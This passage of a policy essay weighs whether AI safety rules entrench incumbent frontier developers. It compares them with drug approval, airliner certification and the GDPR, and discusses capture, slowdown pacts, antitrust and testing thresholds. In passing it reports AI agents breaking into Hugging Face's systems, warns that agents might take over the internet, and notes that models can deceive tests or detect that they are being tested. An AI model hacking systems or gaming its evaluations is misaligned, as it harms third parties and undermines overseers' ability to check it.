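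Peltzman's article leaves out drug safety, the part most relevant to AI. He reported only that a companion study of unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs raised the estimated net cost. His equation also didn't account for changes in science or in doctors' attitudes after thalidomide, and he attributed whatever it couldn't explain to the law.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which regulated drugs more lightly until 1971. If scientists were running out of easy discoveries, British research should also have become less productive, and it did. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a third of its earlier level in Britain and a sixth in the United States. They estimated from a fuller analysis that regulation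 had multiplied the cost of each new American drug by 1.8 to 2.3. That accounted for more than a third of the total rise in cost, with much of the rise due to other causes.

The earlier rules affected competition unevenly. The table shows figures from Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, which measured innovation by a new drug's sales in its first three years.

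| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies introducing at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four most innovative companies' share of innovation | 46.2% | 54.6% | 61.0% |
| Four largest companies' share of innovation | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

Some of this would have happened even if the law had affected every company equally, because 76 drugs will usually come from fewer companies than 233 drugs would. The largest companies' share of sales also hardly changed. But old drugs keep selling for years, so a loss of new competitors could take more than a decade to show up in sales.

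Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, again used British trends for comparison and found a much clearer advantage for large companies. Smaller American companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest companies' productivity fell only moderately, and they apparently gained more from weaker competition than they lost. This is the strongest evidence of entrenchment in the three industries.

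One reason, Grabowski and Vernon suggest, is that a multinational company could sell a drug abroad while it waited for the FDA. In 1960–62, about a tenth of American-discovered drugs were still unavailable in the United States when they went on sale in Britain. By 1972–74, nearly two-thirds were. The FDA's average review had meanwhile grown from 7 months to 27, a long time for a small company with no foreign sales.

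It is hard to say whether the safety gain and the loss of competition came from the same provision. The 1938 safety review stopped thalidomide while companies were still introducing dozens of new drugs a year, so a safety test alone did not prevent competition. The 1962 law then added control over human trials, required proof of effectiveness and removed the review deadline. The first change had the most obvious safety purpose, while the other two probably added much of the cost and delay. None of these studies can separate the effects of the three changes. OpenAI's proposal for AI tests includes the kind of deadline that Congress removed for drugs.

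More recent changes have loosened drug rules. *Peltzman Revisited* reports that after the United States eased barriers to generic drugs in 2017, more companies entered the market and prices fell. It also finds very large net benefits from the faster approval of vaccines in 2020. The vaccines still went through large clinical trials, so that finding is better evidence against slow approval than against testing.

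### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

A company that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design. The company and the agency first agree which rules apply and how the company will show that it meets them. The company then does the calculations, ground tests and test flights, and the FAA reviews the evidence and conducts some test flights itself. The manufacturer also needs approval for its factory, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate. The process usually takes years.

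From February 2009 to January 2025, American passenger airlines had no crash that killed more than one person. Certification deserves only part of the credit, since pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation also improved. No comparable country has modern airlines without certification, so nobody can measure how much certification contributed.

The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's own employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf, because they know the aircraft well and the agency has too few engineers to check everything itself. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this role, and the FAA office that supervised them had a few dozen staff.

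The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically, using readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off on two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee's investigation found in 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA, and that some Boeing employees acting for the agency had known about problems and not passed them on. US airlines could not fly the MAX for about 20 months.

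In aircraft certification, rules that favoured an incumbent also weakened safety. An established manufacturer can have hundreds of employees authorised to approve work on the FAA's behalf, while a newcomer without them has to wait for the FAA's own staff. Boeing also certified the 737 MAX as a change to a design the FAA had first approved in 1967, so parts of it could meet older standards, an option closed to a challenger with no such certificate to amend. Stricter supervision of Boeing and less reliance on the old certificate would have improved both safety and competition, although the FAA would have needed more engineers.

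Certification is probably not the main reason Boeing and Airbus dominate the market for large airliners. Canada's Bombardier got its C Series certified, but spending about $6 billion on the programme nearly ruined the company, and in 2018 it handed control of the programme to Airbus for a token payment. Lockheed certified its TriStar in 1972 and later stopped making airliners because it had lost so much money on them. Certification was a bigger obstacle for Mitsubishi, which had to redesign its SpaceJet to meet the standards and gave up in 2023, after 15 years, without a certificate.

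Three cases are too few to estimate what percentage of the cost of entering a market comes from regulation. Regulatory and development costs also overlap, because manufacturers would probably test their wings even if no law required it. But even if certification made up as much as a fifth of Bombardier's $6 billion, a challenger that didn't need it would still have needed $4.8 billion, as well as airlines willing to buy from a company that might not survive to supply spare parts.

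### Websites after the GDPR

The GDPR, which took effect on 25 May 2018, limits how companies collect and share personal data. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Most websites use outside vendors to sell advertisements, count visitors or host videos, and these vendors usually receive some data about each visitor.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded the vendors on more than 27,000 popular websites. They scanned each site just before the law took effect and up to 13 more times by December, using a connection that appeared to come from France. They measured concentration by summing the squares of the vendors' percentage market shares, so that ten equal companies score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000.

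| Change from just before the GDPR | After one week | By the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | −15% | About 0 |
| Concentration of all vendors | +17% | +1% |
| Advertising vendors per website | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration of advertising vendors | +25% | +6% |

Google and Facebook accounted for the rise in concentration. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Concentration among the other vendors fell slightly.

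Concentration rose by similar amounts on websites with and without tools for asking visitors' consent. This suggests the websites themselves chose the larger vendors, perhaps because those vendors offered a better product or seemed less likely to get the websites fined. Start-ups fear a similar effect from AI laws that formally exempt them, because a cautious hospital, for example, might prefer a supplier with a large compliance department.

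The one-week results are more reliable than those for the end of the year. Johnson and colleagues had no unaffected group of websites to compare with, because the law also changed how sites outside Europe behaved. Websites' use of vendors was already growing before the GDPR, which could explain some of the rebound, as could weak enforcement, since regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. The scans also counted connections between companies, not prices or revenue, so they do not show whether Google could charge more.

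In this case the privacy gain and the loss of competition did come largely from the same provision. The law pushed websites to share data with fewer companies, and the websites dropped small vendors more readily than large ones. Both effects then mostly disappeared together.

### Apps after the GDPR

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect. Those apps had only about 3% of total use, so the loss was less serious than it sounds.

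The fall in new apps matters more. Entry fell by 47%, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, so some of the missing apps would have been popular. Using a model of how readily people substitute one app for another, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit to users by about a third. That estimate assumes that developers can hardly predict which apps will succeed. If they mostly abandoned weaker apps, the loss would be smaller.

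The gain in privacy was modest. The share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to a phone's location, fell from about 50% to 44%, but the drop was only about two percentage points after allowing for an existing downward trend. Permissions are a crude measure, though, because they do not show what developers did with the data.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had removed many of the missing apps. It had begun clearing out old and low-quality apps at about the same time, and more than 116,000 disappeared in a single day almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store had no similar drop. Janßen and colleagues had considered some of Google's policy changes but not this one. Their comparison by country also leaves the cause unclear. In the following year, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared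 with 38% to 50% in six countries outside the EU. The law may have affected developers everywhere, or something else may have caused most of the exits.

The evidence on new apps is stronger because entry also fell by about half in Apple's store, a drop that Google's clear-out cannot explain. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

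The losses in apps came partly from provisions that did little for privacy directly. In the survey, 85% of developers complained about administrative burdens, and some mentioned the cost of legal advice and data protection officers. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter, but 16% of apps that asked for none also disappeared. The GDPR applies to a developer working alone as well as to Google, and it lightens only a few duties for small companies. A size threshold like California's could have spared many of these developers, though it would also have exempted small apps that misused data.

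### How far the comparisons apply to frontier AI

The drug industry had 51 companies introducing new products before 1962, and the app stores had hundreds of thousands of developers. Frontier AI has about five companies. A rule that cut their number by the same proportion as in the drug industry would leave two. With so few companies, nobody could do a statistical study like Thomas's, and one company's bad year could be mistaken for the effect of a law.

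Frontier AI is more like airliners than drugs or apps, because entering the market is expensive even without regulation. Testing is a large part of the cost of developing a drug, so a stricter testing rule could double the cost of a new one. By contrast, the $5 million a year assumed earlier for an AI company's compliance is 2.5% of the roughly $200 million in chip rental for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The GDPR's effect on apps is an even worse guide to AI, because a few thousand euros in legal fees can be enough to stop a solo developer.

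A successful drug can sell for decades, so a company may survive an extra 20 months of review, but a frontier model would be out of date long before those months were up. The number of new drugs fell after Congress removed the FDA's review deadline, and an AI regulator without a deadline could hurt a challenger more through delay than through fees.

The other large difference between drugs and AI is that AI can harm people who never bought it, which favours stricter rules. Peltzman argued that the drug market partly corrected itself, and found that drugs which experts doubted lost about 13% of their market share each year. Markets can correct themselves this way when the customer is the one harmed. But a criminal may use an AI model to break into the systems of a bank that never bought the model, and the bank cannot protect itself by switching to another. Customers may even prefer the model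 with fewer safeguards. A cost-benefit study that counted only buyers, as Peltzman's mostly did, would leave out most of the harm that AI testing is meant to prevent.

An AI regulator would also have a harder job than the FDA or the FAA. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that copying drug approval directly would suit frontier AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define and partly because nobody can reliably estimate how likely the harms are. The FDA can ask whether a pill lowers blood pressure, and the FAA can ask how often a part is likely to fail. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, complained in 2026 that nobody knew what made certain American models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. A vague standard is probably hardest on challengers, which have less experience of what officials will accept and less money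 to keep trying.

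## The regulatory capture argument and the replies to it

Critics who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, or shaping rules for their own benefit, usually do so in a sentence or two. In full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The leading developers ask for the rules.
2. The rules cost challengers more, or close the routes by which they could catch up.
3. The leaders know this.
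4. So the rules mainly serve the leaders.

The first premise is true of Anthropic, which has asked for chip controls, mandatory testing and action on distillation. Whether the second is true depends on the rule. The Diffusion Rule gave Google a far higher chip limit in Malaysia than any local company could get, while California's SB 53 puts most of its duties on the largest developers. The third is easy to accept because these companies employ many lawyers and economists.

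Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because "mainly" requires a comparison with what everybody else gains. Suppose a testing rule earns the leaders an extra $5 billion and prevents a cyberattack that would have cost the public $100 billion. The leaders asked for the rule, profited from it and knew they would, but it mainly served the public.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

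The modern theory of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. Many economists had assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures. Stigler reasoned that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. If a rule moves $300 million a year from 300 million people to three companies, each person loses $1, so hardly anyone will spend a day trying to stop it, but each company gains $100 million and will spend millions to get it.

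Stigler listed what an industry might want from the state, including subsidies, fixed prices, limits on new competitors and restrictions on substitute products. He pointed out that the board regulating American airlines had admitted no new major carrier since it was created in 1938. In AI, a testing rule could limit new competitors, and a ban on distillation or Chinese open-weight models could restrict substitutes.

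Stigler's theory does not easily explain why some rules have passionate supporters who gain nothing from them. Bruce Yandle, then an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer agency, offered an explanation in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegally while the shops were shut. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the two groups did not need to coordinate.

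The self-interested supporters often affect what form a rule takes more than whether it exists. In 1977 Congress in effect made new coal-fired power stations install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal from the western states. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air. Eastern mining companies, whose coal contained more sulphur, wanted to take away their western competitors' advantage. A limit on sulphur emissions could have cleaned the air without removing that advantage.

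The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's phrase to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and chief executives who would profit from barriers against start-ups as the bootleggers. His own firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in start-ups that such rules might burden. The comparison fits AI less well than alcohol because one person can be both. Amodei may believe all his warnings about AI and also expect Anthropic to benefit from his proposals.

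### Motive and effect

A rule can entrench incumbents even if nobody intended it to. The market for website vendors became more concentrated in the week after the GDPR took effect, although European legislators did not write it to help Google. A company can also lobby for a rule to hurt its rivals that ends up mostly burdening the company itself. Intent and effect therefore need separate evidence, and emails proving that a chief executive wanted a barrier to entry would not show that the rule created one.

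A company's motives still matter when outsiders can't check its claims. A proposal reveals less about those motives the more likely a selfish company would be to make it too. Suppose a company is equally likely to care mostly about safety or mostly about profit. If a safety-focused company would propose an industry-wide slowdown 80% of the time and a profit-focused one 60% of the time, the proposal raises the chance that the company is safety-focused from 50% to only 57%. If the company instead does something expensive that a safety-focused company would do 40% of the time and a profit-focused one only 5% of the time, the chance rises to 89%. These percentages are invented to illustrate why actions that cost a company money are better evidence of its motives than its essays.

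### The proposals to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training and that developers might have to slow down so that society could adapt.

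In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a plan to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Amodei worried that models had begun to speed up the development of their successors. He also thought that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could take over the internet if it misbehaved as OpenAI's agents had. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in every frontier company, getting companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. He wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

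Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea by that night. Their endorsement is weak evidence about their motives, since the leading companies could keep their position in a slowdown that applies to everyone. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would avoid "sacrificing commercial advantage".

Who gains from a limit depends on whom it slows. Suppose the leader's models improve by 10 points a year on some scale, and a challenger is 5 points, or six months, behind. If a rule halves everyone's speed, the challenger is still 5 points behind but needs a year to reach the leader's current level, so the leader can sell a better model for twice as long before the challenger matches it. If the rule halves only the leader's speed, the challenger catches up in a year. Amodei's proposed waiting period would be closer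 to the second case, because followers might escape it.

### What Anthropic's delay cost

At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also adopted the 14-day waiting period described earlier, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives median estimates from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, of how much time these measures would gain. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

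| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks later | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
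| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The estimates are low because research continues during the delays. While Anthropic waits to start pretraining, its staff can run smaller experiments, and during a waiting period they can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks 2–3 days is a little too low. The two sets of estimates also aren't independent evidence, since they come from the same model.

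The delay could cost Anthropic much more than it gains in safety. If its rivals don't wait, Anthropic loses 23% of the 26-week selling period assumed earlier. Its willingness to risk that loss is reasonable evidence that it will give up some revenue for its stated beliefs. Investors did not seem alarmed, though. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading can't show what the delay will cost, but the rise is a reason not to treat the announcement as a great sacrifice.

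The delay applies only to Anthropic and gives a challenger up to six extra weeks to catch up, so it is not evidence of entrenchment.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's new name for AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It does not slow anyone down, which may be why Nvidia's Jensen Huang could sign it even though he had opposed Amodei's plan.

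*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. The accord creates no legal duties. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

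A voluntary promise by six large companies can't keep a start-up out of the market, but it could still serve those companies by making a compulsory law seem less urgent. Stigler's reasoning applies to rules that an industry avoids as well as to those it obtains, so capture can make regulation too weak as easily as it can make it too burdensome for newcomers.

The accord could affect challengers later, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and the text leaves open the possibility that Congress might eventually turn the measures into law. Google would have little difficulty finding independent directors for a safety committee, but a start-up whose board consists of two founders and an investor would have to recruit them to meet a requirement it had no part in writing.

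### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be promising one another not to develop or release products.

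A safety motive might not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead concedes that courts might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies.

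The features that make a pause effective also make it legally risky. A company can lawfully pause alone, but its rivals will carry on. If several companies sign a contract with inspections and penalties, each has more reason to trust the others, but the contract is also good evidence of an illegal agreement. Felstead thinks an arrangement in which each company separately hired the same auditor to trigger pauses would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

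Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, alleging that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint contains no leaked documents and calls the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that certain safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for one, and a colleague confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers object to the agreement's effect, whatever the companies' motives, and don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

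AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said companies asking for both regulations and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

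Ferguson is right to worry about the combination. If four leading companies slow down together, a fifth can overtake them, so their agreement will last only if something holds back the fifth company too, as a regulation could. But a sincere safety pause has the same weakness, because it achieves little if a less careful company takes the lead. Amodei pairs his plan with continued export controls for that reason. A cartel and a genuine safety pause would need much the same barriers, so the barriers don't show which one the companies want. Who decides when the pause begins and ends matters more, as does whether anyone outside the companies can check what they do with the time.

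Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. The Chamber, which lobbies for business, did not name them. One expert said that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Companies can already ask the FTC or the Justice Department for an opinion on a planned agreement, but according to Just Security, an answer often takes months.

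Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop when their models reach specified capabilities. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem would mostly disappear. The capture problem would remain, because the leading companies would lobby over which capabilities Congress specified.

### Critics on the left and right

Many critics on the left want more regulation but don't trust the companies to design it. Noah (2026) takes this position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

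In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would make competitors adopt practices it already has. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. He expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earn a fifth of what its staff at the next desk earn, and to depend on Anthropic's funders if those funders pay them as well as its staff. METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report shows that an evaluator can resist such pressure, but METR published it only five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team, too soon to test Karpf's prediction.

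Karpf objects mostly to voluntary monitoring, which he thinks needs the threat of government penalties behind it. Amodei asked for legal requirements in November, so the two now agree on more than the tone of Karpf's article suggests. They still differ over who should write the rules.

Conservative critics more often doubt that the government should have these powers at all. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asks why officials would be better judges of safety than the people who build the models, and quotes Amodei's own warning that smarter models are better at deceiving tests. That warning is a serious objection to relying on tests, but it concerns the safety benefit and would apply equally if Anthropic had opposed the law. dossier.today's *The Federal AI Moat* does make the capture charge, arguing that once a company leads its market, "the most valuable thing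 the government can sell you is a fence".

### Capital already limits entry

Supporters of the rules often reply that start-ups can't enter the frontier market anyway. Compliance costs little compared with the price of the chips. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) found the AI industry highly concentrated at several levels and argued for more regulation as a remedy.

This answers the charge that a moderate testing cost protects incumbents, but it strengthens the same charge against limits on distillation or open-weight models. If almost no one can afford to train a frontier model, challengers depend more on cheaper ways of getting a good model, and a rule that closes those off hurts them more.

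### Some incumbents oppose the rules

Nvidia has fought chip controls, and trade groups for large technology companies opposed SB 53, so the first premise of the capture argument is not true of the whole industry. Lobbying disclosures don't show this split well because they list total spending and topics but usually not a company's position. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. These totals cover all issues, including AI.

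Campaign donations don't suggest an AI industry united behind strict rules. Leading the Future, a political group that wants a light national framework in place of state AI laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as a personal donor. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. These two sums leave out other donors and later spending.

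A rule can serve some incumbents at the expense of others, so capture is possible even when the industry is divided. If Anthropic already does most of what a law would require, the law could help it compete against both Meta and a start-up. But opposition from some incumbents rules out the simplest version of the charge, that "Big AI" as a whole is seeking regulation to keep competitors out.

Anthropic's relations with the government are better evidence about its motives. In June 2026, the government took the company's best models off the market for 20 days, according to Parekh. Amodei still wants officials to have the power to block models. A purely self-interested company would hesitate to give that power to an administration that had recently used a similar power against it. But Amodei also asks for a well-defined procedure, which might have protected Anthropic in June.

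### Supporters with nothing to sell

Some of the people asking for a slowdown have no AI company to protect, and they often want a much longer slowdown than those who do. The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing down isn't enough and the driver has to stop. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the sponsors of three state laws, calls recent incidents a "warning shot". The 1,386 employees who signed the July statement are less independent, since many presumably own shares in their companies.

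Sincere supporters of regulation make it hard to argue that the companies invented the danger to sell regulation. But Yandle's theory predicts such supporters, so their existence doesn't show whether a particular rule entrenches incumbents.

Independent safety advocates have asked for stricter testing rules than Anthropic has. Anthropic's proposed waiting period is 14 days, while Lifland thinks even 60 to 90 is too short. Anthropic's October draft bill would have let evaluators certify themselves, which safety advocates attacked. In both cases the company's version was easier on the company, so self-interest seems to have led it to reduce its own duties more than to increase those of its rivals. Anthropic also wants tight chip controls that hurt its competitors, but these have independent support. Mowshowitz, who considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, backs the same three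 chip bills as Amodei.

### A selfish proposal can still be right

In the late 1980s DuPont, the world's largest producer of the CFCs that were destroying the ozone layer, supported an international agreement to limit them and expected to sell the replacements. The agreement worked, and the ozone layer is recovering. DuPont's profits were a good reason to check its claims, but they did not make them false.

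This reply defeats any argument that Anthropic's proposals are bad simply because the company profits from them. But it gives no reason to think the proposals are good, so supporters still need evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word. Outside evaluators can supply some of that evidence for testing by examining the models and publishing what they find. The case for chip controls and distillation limits depends more on predictions about what China and the leading American companies would do if the American lead were longer or shorter, which no evaluator can test in advance.

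## Can the safety benefit be kept without the barrier to entry?

Some safety rules work by keeping companies out. Others keep companies out only because of the way legislators wrote them, and those can be rewritten. Four questions help to tell the two apart:

1. Does the benefit come from excluding someone, or from a check that anyone could pass?
2. Is the cost fixed, or does it grow with the size of the company?
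3. Would exempting small companies leave a serious risk uncovered?
4. Could a less restrictive rule achieve the same?

The table splits chip controls by target and distillation limits by what they forbid, because the answers differ.

| Measure | Exclusion or check | Cost to a challenger | Serious risk if small companies are exempt | Less restrictive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls on Chinese developers | Exclusion | Loss of access at any price | Yes, small buyers can pass chips on | Supervised rental, which gives up some of the American lead |
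| Chip licences for countries such as Malaysia | A check that American owners skip | Mostly fixed | Yes, for the same reason | The same vetting for every owner |
| Compulsory testing | A check | Mostly fixed | Yes, if the model is capable enough | A short screening test, with full tests only for models that need them |
| Rule against fraudulent distillation | A check on identity | Small | Yes, a distiller can work through small companies | Probably none |
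| Rule against imitating a model | Exclusion of competitors | Highest for companies with no frontier model of their own | Little, if someone tests the finished model | A fraud rule combined with testing |

### Where the barrier is the benefit

A Chinese developer cannot gain access to Blackwell chips by taking safety precautions. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the next month its supply of rented chips got tighter. If the controls are meant to preserve an American lead, anything that helps Moonshot catch up reduces their benefit by about as much as it lowers the barrier to entry.

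Rhodium Group's transactional policy could turn the exclusion into a check. Chinese companies would rent compute from American cloud companies, and the government could require tests before a customer began a very large training run. The United States would have 7 times China's compute in 2027 instead of 12 times. Anyone who wants the longest possible lead would object to that, but the policy may appeal to someone who mainly fears an untested model, because the cloud company could stop the run.

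Denying compute could also make the target's models less safe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. In the model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner. Below a certain number of companies, extra resources also make a catastrophe less likely when AGI arrives, because the companies put more into safety too. The model covers companies competing in one industry, not one country denying chips to another, so it is only a loose guide to China. But it gives some support to the worry that a developer short of chips will cut back on testing.

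The harm to third countries is easier to avoid, because investigators can check who controls a company in Malaysia, for example, and whether its chips stay where they are. The US government could exempt any company that passed these checks, as it could have done under the Diffusion Rule.

### Checks that only some can pass

Testing is open to all only if challengers can find an evaluator and know what counts as passing. METR's review of Anthropic suggests that the second condition is harder to meet. If Congress required strong evidence that a model would never act against its developer's intentions, perhaps no developer could provide it. If the law also let existing models stay on sale, it would completely protect the incumbents, even though it applied the same standard to every new model.

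For distillation, the difficulty is banning fraud without also banning imitation. Existing law already covers some of the fraud. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld hacking convictions against people who used other people's credentials to get protected records from a public state website. A distiller who returns under a false name after losing an account is in a similar position. Sokhansanj warns against defining distillation as trade secret theft under the espionage laws, since private companies might then bring the same claim against ordinary competitors. A start-up that used an honest account could be sued under a definition that Congress meant for Chinese fraudsters.

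### Paying for evaluators together

Anthropic's framework suggests that the government fund evaluators or that developers pay into a common fund. In an invented example, a fund pays for ten reviews a year at $4 million each. Covered developers have a combined revenue of $200 billion, so a levy of 0.02% of revenue raises the $40 million needed. A company with $500 million in revenue pays $100,000, instead of the $8 million it would have paid to hire its own evaluator for two reviews. A company with $50 billion pays $10 million. Any levy in proportion to revenue removes most of the disadvantage of being small.

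Anthropic also suggests that officials rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, at least where the stakes are high. This is meant to stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, but it would help challengers too, because Google could not outbid a newcomer for the best evaluators.

Drug regulation offers some precedent for lowering the cost of safety review for small companies. American drug companies have paid for FDA reviewers through fees since 1992, and the FDA can waive the fee for a small company's first application. Public evaluators can also sometimes work fast enough for the AI market. The British and American AI institutes published tests of Kimi K3's hacking skills a week after its release. Those tests covered only hacking, though, and a full review of a developer's safeguards takes longer.

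A common fund does not create more evaluators, at least at first, so some companies would still have to wait during a shortage. The law would have to set the order, and it could protect challengers with a deadline like the one in OpenAI's proposal.

### Thresholds based on abilities

A revenue threshold exempts a small company even if its model is dangerous. A capability threshold would instead apply the full duties to any developer, however small, whose model could, for example, break into a company network without help. A challenger with a harmless model would be exempt from the full duties however much it earned.

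Every developer near the threshold would have to take a screening test, and a short test can easily miss a dangerous capability. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, a ten-attempt test has about a 35% chance of seeing no successes and wrongly clearing it. With 30 attempts, the chance falls to 4%. A developer that has spent $20 million on a training run of 10^25 FLOP can presumably afford the extra attempts. Software can run most of them, which would give evaluators more time for the difficult cases.

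The screening test can still underestimate a model's abilities, either because nobody has yet found the right way to use the model or because it detects that it is being tested. Neither problem affects a compute threshold. It probably makes sense to use compute to decide which developers take the screening test, and their models' abilities to decide which of them have the full duties.

### Gradual duties

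Legislators could also phase in the duties after a company crosses a threshold. In the first year, the company might only have to report incidents and take the screening test. It would publish a safety framework in the second year and have its first audit in the third. If its revenue was $500 million when it crossed the threshold and doubled every year, it would have $2 billion in revenue by the time all the duties applied. Duties costing $5 million would then take 0.25% of its revenue instead of 1%.

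Anthropic similarly suggests that enforcement start lighter, tighten as models improve and evaluators gain experience, and include fines in proportion to worldwide revenue.

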